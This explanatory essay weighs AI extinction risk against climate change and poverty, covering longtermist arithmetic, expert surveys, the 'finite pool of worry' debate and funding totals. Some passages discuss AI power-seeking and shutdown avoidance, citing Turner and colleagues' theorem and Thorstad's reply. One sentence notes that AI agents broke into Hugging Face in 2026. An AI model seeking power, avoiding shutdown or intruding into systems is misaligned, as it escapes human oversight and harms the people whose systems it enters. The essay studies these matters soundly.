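Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million lives, counting only people now alive. Counting future people as well, the expected gain is a twentieth of a century of human survival, or about 500 million lives. Including them therefore makes AI safety about six times as valuable, a substantial increase but far short of the trillions in longtermist calculations.

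The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", with high risk now and much lower risk later. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds ten centuries to humanity's expected future, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%. But this reply needs an explanation of why the risk would fall so far and stay low. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examined the leading explanations and found them weak. A *Summary* of that paper gives the example of settling other planets, which would help against some dangers but probably not against misaligned AI or engineered disease, the dangers that worry people most.

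Longtermists who work on AI have a better explanation of why this century might be exceptional. Bostrom and Tallinn both think that a superintelligence with the right goals would make the other risks much easier to manage. If so, getting AI right is worth a great deal. But accepting this means believing that the most dangerous technology ever built will, if all goes well, protect humanity almost perfectly for a very long time. That could be true, but there is little evidence for it yet. Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction is one valuable priority among several.

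*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a related result in economics. A higher risk of extinction gives people who plan for their descendants less reason to invest in the future, and so less incentive to prevent extinction. The paper treats this as a trap and recommends binding treaties on carbon, weapons and AI safety to escape it.

### Small probabilities multiplied by huge numbers

In a 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill supposed that only 10^14 people were still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would then be worth as much as saving a million lives. Bostrom reached even stranger results with larger populations.

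The philosopher Émile Torres attacked these calculations in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres imagined Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes it very slightly more likely that 10^14 unborn people will exist. By their reasoning they would have to toss a coin, which Torres finds appalling. Many philosophers who are otherwise friendly to longtermism also worry that if a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small, then whoever describes the largest prize will win every argument about what to fund.

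Defenders of putting AI first answer that many experts put the probability of extinction from AI at several per cent, which isn't tiny. This is a good answer for governments and very large funders, but a donor also has to ask how much difference a donation makes. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a gift of $5,000 lowers it by about one in two billion, whereas the same gift spent on malaria saves roughly one child.

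People accept a tiny chance of making a difference when they vote. But everyone understands how enough votes produce a winner, whereas nobody has shown that enough money would produce safe superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill took seriously the objection that most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to predict. Their answer relied on conditions that tend to last once the world has entered them, of which extinction is the clearest example. This shows that preventing extinction would matter permanently, but not that a particular research grant helps to prevent it.

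*Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and cautions against taking very small probabilities at face value. Suppose physicists calculate the danger at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true danger in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A person who is sure that AI can't cause extinction should allow for mistakes in the same way. So should a longtermist who values a change in risk of one part in a billion billion, because the chance that the money spent on it does harm by accident is far larger.

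### Counting only people alive now

The same 2008 paper argues for taking extinction seriously without relying on any view about future generations. Destroying the Earth would be at least as bad as killing the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. A probability *p* of destroying it is therefore at least as bad as 6.5 billion × *p* certain deaths. With today's population, a 1% risk of extinction is at least as bad as 82 million certain deaths.

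The break-even example in the previous section uses this reasoning, which avoids nearly all of the objections above. It requires only a sizeable probability of extinction in the next few decades and some prospect of reducing it, not assumptions about settling space, the value of creating people, or what happens after 2100. Many people who fear superintelligence probably reason in roughly this way, so a refutation of longtermism doesn't answer them.

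Caution can lead a donor to favour either AI safety or poverty relief. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will give extinction extra weight, while one who mainly wants to be sure of having helped will buy mosquito nets, because any one gift to AI safety will almost certainly change nothing. Both attitudes seem reasonable, and donors can't choose between them by arithmetic alone.

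*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a weaker principle: the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. The paper responds to pieces, including a *Nature* editorial, that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as a distraction. People apply the principle when they insure a house against fire, and it is hard to reject. But it only shows that AI deserves some attention. How much it deserves, and how much should be diverted from malaria or climate work, depends on the probability of the harm and on what the attention would achieve.

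### Why climate change often ranks lower

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in 1,000 from climate change. Tallinn took a similar view that year, telling CNBC that climate change was "not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". In a runaway scenario, warming would keep causing more warming, as it probably did on Venus. Most climate scientists consider this very unlikely on Earth.

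Tallinn's remark is less dismissive than it sounds if "existential risk" has its technical meaning. Warming could kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly in countries that did little to cause it, and still leave survivors able to rebuild. Ord accepted that the consequences could be very bad. Torres complained in Current Affairs that longtermists treat everything short of that technical threshold as minor. Bostrom once described a disaster that destroyed civilisation but allowed recovery as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He also warned against spending on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which Singer called harsh language.

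Longtermism can have implications for poor countries that are worse than neglect. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later directed grants at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer workers produce more innovation and so have larger effects on the future. Torres treats this as evidence that longtermism is dangerous. It is at least a good reason to doubt that distant consequences should outweigh everything else. Most longtermists don't draw Beckstead's conclusion, but they need some principle besides total future value to reject it.

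The low estimate for climate change is uncertain. Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have studied catastrophic warming too little, and that warming of 3°C or more gets too little attention for how likely it is. They wanted more work on how heat could combine with famine, war and disease to bring down societies. Anyone who looks only for a temperature that would kill everyone directly will miss these combinations. But a lack of study doesn't make a risk high, and Ord's climate estimate of one in 1,000 would have to be 100 times higher to match his estimate for AI. The lack of study is only a reason not to be very reassured by the climate estimate.

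Some longtermists rank climate change higher than Ord's numbers imply. MacAskill and colleagues list both preventing it and guiding the development of AI as ways to improve humanity's long-term prospects. A person who counts deaths and suffering this century, without treating extinction as a special category, will also give climate change much more weight, because so much of its harm is certain or nearly certain.

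These disagreements became public with the 2023 statement, which compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) complained that the statement didn't mention catastrophic climate change, which had "very likely already begun". They held that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, and that people misusing AI would cause disasters long before AI did so on its own. If signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argued, the company leaders among them ought to shut down their data centres.

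The omission proves little, since the statement only gave examples of global priorities. The argument about urgency was stronger, but it has since weakened. By July 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees were asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI development because they thought such automation might be close. The challenge to the company leaders is harder to answer, and most of them are still building larger systems.

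In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the choice between working on AI and working on other problems. They see a "false appearance of scarcity", because work on building safe machines could also help solve the other problems. This may be true of some research, but the money and time it takes still can't be used elsewhere.

### How far experts disagree

Individual estimates cover almost the entire range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Hinton and 10–25% for Amodei. LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero, so he, Bengio and Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, differ by as much as 20 percentage points. The figures aren't strictly comparable because many experts give no time limit, and some mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control.

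Surveys help because they ask everyone the same question. In the largest, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, publishing the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Jones used those results to estimate how much to spend. The paper also reports a 2022 tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events.

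The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest results, from a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The respondents belong to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The table also includes MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of 272 experts on harms between 2025 and 2030.

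| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
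| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 10% |
| 272 AI experts (MIT) | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for example over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

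The MIT figures are very weak evidence about extinction, although they look the most alarming, because a cyberattack that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe if it did enough damage.

In 2022, AI experts thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and months of debate, with prizes for persuading the other side, did little to close the gap. AI experts may know more about the technology, but people who expect it to be powerful are also more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters have better records on political questions over a few years, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

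The 2026 panel's estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Robots are a long way behind, but by late 2026 progress in mathematics and software already looks faster than in the slow scenario, which is a reason to give the 2% figure less weight.

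The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These figures probably understate the risk from climate change. The forecasters counted only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so they would not have counted warming that killed 800 million people over fifty years.

The estimates also allow a rough comparison with malaria. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least 820 million people. At a probability of 2% to 10%, that amounts to between 16 million and 82 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 220,000 to 1.1 million a year. Malaria now kills about 600,000 people a year, which is within that range. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 31 million expected deaths. On these figures, neither problem is negligible compared with the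 other, although people know far more about how to prevent malaria.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

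The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the concepts that safety researchers use. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that systems with very different final goals would all seek power and resources, or knew only the name. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help, and they might, but it may also be that people who are already worried read more about safety. The sample was small, with a response rate of 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many sceptics evidently don't want the subject ignored.

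Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning leaves a large gap. Power would help an AI achieve many goals, much as money would help most people, but it doesn't follow that the AI will seek power by any means. Most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught, because they also care about other people and the law. Showing that AI threatens extinction requires showing that many systems would care so little about such things that they would disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

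Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards in their model, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same theorem, most agents would choose to enter it. So either the danger has an easy solution or counting options is a poor way to predict what an intelligent system will do.

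Thorstad is less convincing on whether real systems will have decent values. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when Thorstad asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to cure cancer faster. A system's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do while pursuing a difficult task. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 illustrate this, though breaking into a company's computers is very far from seeking control of humanity. Thorstad has shown that a leading argument for extinction risk is incomplete, but not that the risk is small.

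### False precision and the consequences of doubt

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, objects to using numbers to make this comparison. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that long-term risks are real but think longtermists mistake polls of expert opinion for measured probabilities. Nobody can repeat the invention of superintelligence many times to measure how often it leads to disaster. Multiplying such guesses by endless future generations makes any present harm look trivial, including violations of human rights, which many people think no benefit can outweigh. Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, simple causes. The erosion of rights could weaken democracies until they were unable to cooperate against a global threat, which might be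 as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

The surveys themselves provide good evidence for the charge of false precision. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. These are nearly the same question, yet the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, a median of 5% for extinction can't be very exact.

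Estimates can still help donors, who have to choose with or without them, because others can criticise a stated guess. Some forecasters have also begun to examine the political dangers that concern AlgorithmWatch. The 2026 panel estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. The objection about endless generations is much stronger, but it applies only to the longtermist calculation, not to the argument based on people alive today.

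At the end of the June 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that if the threat from AI is less likely than longtermists believe, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. The amount of doubt needed to change a donor's mind depends on what the donor thinks the money can achieve. In the break-even example, somebody who believes that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk should prefer AI safety whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1%. The health programmes are the better choice only if the estimate is below about 0.24%, which is lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

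## Does worry about AI reduce concern for other problems?

The comparisons so far assume that people decide how to divide their money and time. Many critics think worry about AI does damage even if nobody makes such a decision. Their distraction claim is that concern about AI extinction reduces concern or effort for other problems. It describes a causal chain with four steps:

1. People and institutions can pay attention to only a limited number of problems.
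2. Warnings about extinction from AI take up some of that attention.
3. Other problems, such as climate change and poverty, lose attention as a result.
4. Governments, charities and voters then do less about those problems.

Few people would dispute that attention is limited or that warnings of extinction attract some of it. But it could easily be false that this attention comes from other problems, or that a problem with less attention gets less action. People might read about AI in the time they used to spend on football, and a government might go on cutting emissions after newspapers had lost interest in the climate.

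Critics often combine the claim that worry about AI distracts from other problems with the separate view that those problems are more important. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, found both views. Five speakers argued that threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons are more credible than an AI takeover and should get resources first. Four argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. Only the claim about crowding out depends on how attention works, and researchers can test it without knowing how likely extinction is.

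### Finite attention and charismatic threats

Three AI researchers in Montreal and a Google vice president gave one of the fullest versions of this claim in response to the one-sentence statement of May 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every danger. They added that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so a whole society can become fixed on one subject. They concluded that making AI extinction a global priority would take attention from the harms AI already causes, and from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid strike, which could also cause extinction, but which societies spend little on preventing because it is unlikely and a major effort would take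 resources from more pressing problems.

They also thought that rules written with superintelligence in mind could make other problems worse. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help stop a system from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This objection would apply even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

Richards and colleagues claimed that prioritising extinction risk may weaken work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms wouldn't weaken work on extinction risk. Limited attention can't explain this difference, because a parliament that spends a month on facial recognition can't spend the same month on superintelligence. The claim depends on their beliefs that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely and that dealing with present harms would help to prevent it anyway. Somebody who puts the risk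 at 5% and doubts that rules against biased software would restrain a superintelligence has no reason to accept the claim.

A different version gives more weight to emotion. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that threats can have charisma, an idea they take from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others treat as having superhuman powers. In their view, superintelligence has a great deal of charisma, largely because of Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, while climate change has very little. To people in rich countries, climate change mostly means unexpectedly bad weather and bumpy flights, while poor people suffer most of the harm.

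Agar and Vilaça draw on the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain how people respond to environmental dangers. If the hypothesis is right, some of the worry about Skynet would otherwise have gone to climate change.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a frightening film. They accept that ChatGPT gave people some reason to worry more, but think films are responsible for part of the increase, which seems likely. But they also accept that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about an abrupt ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, moved concern about the climate closer to the right level. *The Terminator* could have done the same for AI. To show that people worry too much about superintelligence,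 they would need to estimate how much worry it deserves, but they write: "We offer no such analysis here." Films might even have reduced worry by making the danger sound like science fiction.

Their paper also contains a reason to doubt that worry about AI must harm the climate cause. The world's more than eight billion people can divide the worrying among themselves. Someone who works on AI safety can leave climate change to others, just as a cancer researcher can, provided enough others take it up.

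### Experiments with headlines about AI

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

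Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. These described AI as a threat to human survival for one group, as a cause of present harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and as a benefit for the third. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included every question.

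Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and 0.25 in the June study. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of AI's present harms | February | May | June |
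|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 in May, the only result that suggests distraction, very narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger June study. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

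These results make a large, immediate effect on public opinion unlikely, but they don't exclude other kinds of distraction. Participants read five headlines once, whereas real coverage goes on for years. They also rated each harm separately, so they could express more concern about extinction without expressing less about bias, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

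The experiments also compared one danger from AI with others. A headline about machines killing people may remind readers that AI can be harmful in general, which would help campaigners against biased software but not those against coal. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important other issues in society were, but their article doesn't name the issues or report the answers.

### What Covid-19 did to concern about climate change

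The pandemic was an unusually good chance to test the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, because almost everybody started worrying about the same serious new problem within a few weeks in early 2020. If worry is limited, concern about climate change should have fallen.

The Covid-19 pandemic hardly reduced concern about climate change in Britain. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, when Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown. People rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings didn't change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

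Other events may have hidden a small effect. Between the two surveys, Britain had large climate protests and passed a law to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and Australia had severe wildfires. The survey also measured beliefs about climate change rather than anxiety about it, so it is an imperfect test of worry.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China, using people's own reports, news coverage and Twitter posts. As Covid-19 attracted more worry and attention, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together. The main results also held in a large American sample followed over time.

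In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) studied a representative panel of 7,998 people in Norway. They found that concern about climate change decreased a little during the pandemic, according to a research review in Błaszczyk and Dyczek's *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025). The same review cites a study of several European countries in which it increased.

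Attention to climate change fell much further. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

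Smirnov and Hsieh thought their own Twitter study showed that worry is limited too. *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), a university's account of their research, reports that tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. The number fell as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, even after the researchers allowed for media coverage and natural disasters. The remaining tweets expressed less fear and anger.

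The number of tweets measures attention, so this part of the study agrees with the others. The change in tone is better evidence about worry, but it could have another cause. If the most frightened people stopped tweeting about the climate because they were busy with the pandemic, the average tweet would become calmer even if nobody became less worried. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem, and they show little or no decline in worry.

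Worry may also be the wrong measure for predicting what governments do. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe large survey experiments in which Europeans who read about Covid-19 or Russian military aggression gave less support to climate policies than people who read only about the climate. But in a similar experiment in Germany, the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action. Some studies of earlier recessions found that concern about climate change declined when people faced economic trouble.

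If Covid-19, which killed people's relatives and closed their children's schools, barely reduced worry about the climate, warnings about a future technology probably won't reduce it much either. But the pandemic is an imperfect guide to AI, because the emergency ended, whereas AI could stay in the news for decades. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about poverty in distant countries may be less lasting, and these studies did not measure it.

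### Concern about AI and the climate in 2026

No published study appears to have tested whether worry about AI reduces concern about climate change or poverty, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) comes close. It surveyed an audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The questions covered how great the risk was and how much priority the world should give it. Also asking the audience about climate change and poverty would have given a small, direct test of the distraction claim.

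Opinion polls provide indirect evidence. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, reported by TechSpot, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Over the same period, worry about the climate stayed high. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports a March Gallup poll in which 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming. Gallup has recorded a higher figure only twice since 1989, 46% in 2020 and 45% in 2017.

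So worry about AI rose sharply while worry about the climate was near its record high, which isn't what we would expect if people had a strictly finite pool of worry. This is weak evidence, because heatwaves and fires may have raised climate worry while worry about AI lowered it. The question about AI in daily life also covers jobs and privacy, not just extinction.

Attention to a problem again seems to have differed from concern about it. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) described climate change as a background issue in the US election year, behind prices, conflict in the Middle East, AI and other issues, yet more than half of Americans still considered it a very or moderately big problem. Meanwhile the US government had quickly reversed policies meant to promote clean technology and cut emissions. Action on a problem can evidently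 collapse while worry about it remains high, and a change of government explains this collapse much better than fear of superintelligence does.

The format of a poll question can make concerns appear to compete, or hide competition between them. People who rate each problem separately can call all of them serious, but when they have to name their top concerns, a new one moves others down the list. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That shows AI has become a leading concern, but not that anybody cares less about energy than before.

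Some people also worry about AI because they worry about the climate. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. For them, attention to one problem could easily increase attention to the other.

### When two causes are rivals

The blogger Scott Alexander (2021) thinks the claim that worrying about one problem distracts from another would sound absurd about almost any pair of problems outside AI. *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* replies to defenders of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted more attention to the near-term harms of AI and less to superintelligence. Alexander says nobody argues that people should stop worrying about police brutality because it distracts from police who fake evidence. Campaigns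 against the two probably help each other, since both make the public more suspicious of the police. He says nobody claims that worry about obstruction in Congress distracts from Covid-19 in poor countries either, because the two have so little to do with each other.

Alexander borrows the economic terms complements and substitutes. Two topics are complements if interest in one increases interest in the other, and substitutes if interest in one reduces interest in the other. Many pairs are neither. He finds it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk are almost the only substitutes anybody complains about.

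The examples are a good reason not to assume that all topics compete, but how strange an argument sounds is poor evidence about how attention works. Before 2020, few people would have predicted that a virus would cut climate posts on Facebook by 80%. People also do make such comparisons when they have to set priorities. Effective altruists, for example, compare malaria with AI.

Some AI safety writers think the rivalry is about status. When the public takes warnings of extinction seriously, the people who gave them gain respect, and journalists and officials listen to them on other questions about AI. Critics who called the warnings foolish lose influence, and so do the causes they care about. This would explain why the police example sounds absurd, since mostly the same people campaign against both police brutality and faked evidence. In American politics, by contrast, it sounds natural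 to say that fighting drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, because supporters of the two policies are often opponents.

On this account, worry about AI should draw less attention away from climate change than from the study of biased software. Gebru and the people who warn of extinction compete for authority over AI, but climate scientists keep their authority whatever the public thinks of superintelligence, and some prominent climate figures signed the 2023 statement. However, the account relies on guesses about what critics feel, and many of their objections could be explained more simply. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will call any attention to it a distraction, whoever is asking for it.

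In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction claim as a formal argument. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. Together these effects distract from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had caused any of these effects. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. In California, the governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

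They also used evidence that Grunewald collected in 2023, after warnings of extinction became more common that spring. Google searches for prominent critics of AI's present harms mostly held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Public interest in all aspects of AI was growing at the time, so interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings. Grunewald tried to adjust for this statistically and found mostly small or negligible effects, but considered the evidence weak.

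Grunewald came to think that people should argue about how large the risks are rather than about distraction, because agreement on the risks would end the dispute. It would end much of the dispute, since nobody wants lawmakers to spend time on an imaginary danger. But real dangers can also compete for attention. Discussion of climate change fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though hardly anybody doubted that both were serious.

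Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but accepted that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their conclusion seems fair given the evidence they considered, though a lack of evidence for distraction is weaker than evidence against it. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their analysis deals with the present harms of AI and leaves open whether worry about AI reduces concern for climate change or poverty.

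### Where competition is most likely

Competition is most plausible where a small group has a fixed amount of time and must consider issues one at a time, as in a legislature's calendar, an example Richards and colleagues suggested. A committee that holds ten hearings on AI this year and devotes six to superintelligence has four left for surveillance and job loss, even if every member worries about all three.

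Time at international meetings is also limited. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural at an international meeting, much as climate summits deal with global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. They may well be right, but the focus still left ministers less time for other subjects.

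Climate change and poverty have some protection from losing attention to AI, because they have their own ministries, summits and specialist journalists. Climate negotiators keep working while a technology committee discusses superintelligence. AI competes with these problems for the attention of people who deal with every issue, such as heads of government, party leaders and front-page editors. Those people also have to deal with wars, taxes and elections, and nobody has measured how much of the time they spend on the risk of extinction from AI would otherwise have gone to poor countries or to cutting emissions.

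If superintelligence crowds other problems out of the news, that could do harm even if the public stays worried about them. Officials, companies and lobbyists have more influence over an issue when few people are watching it. A government that wanted to weaken a climate law would find it easier in a month when the news was full of superintelligence, just as it would during a war or a royal wedding.

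## Where the money goes

Spending is better documented than attention, but the records are easy to misread. Campaigners and critics often compare one foundation's yearly grants with a government's whole aid budget, or add up pledges that donors will take a decade to pay.

### How large the budgets are

Coefficient Giving is the largest known charitable funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these grants will take two or three years to spend. The field's total must be higher, because Tallinn and other donors also give and AI companies pay for some safety research.

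Critics have published larger totals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, puts the funding of groups concerned with existential risk from AI at $2.9 billion. That figure includes projected spending as well as past grants. It also includes transfers between organisations, so money that passes from a donor through an intermediary to a research group can be counted twice.

An earlier, lower figure of more than $1 billion featured in a political argument in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, was using Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding comes from very few people, but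 even $2.9 billion, collected over many years, is about a quarter of the lowest estimate of what donors gave to limit climate change in 2024 alone.

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate change mitigation, or about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. The range is wide presumably because gifts from individuals are hard to trace. Foundations alone gave about $6 billion, more than double their 2020 total, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026). Mitigation means cutting emissions, so these figures leave out most spending on things like flood defences. Over 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Most climate philanthropy therefore does not directly help the poor people whom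 warming harms most, although they benefit if emissions fall.

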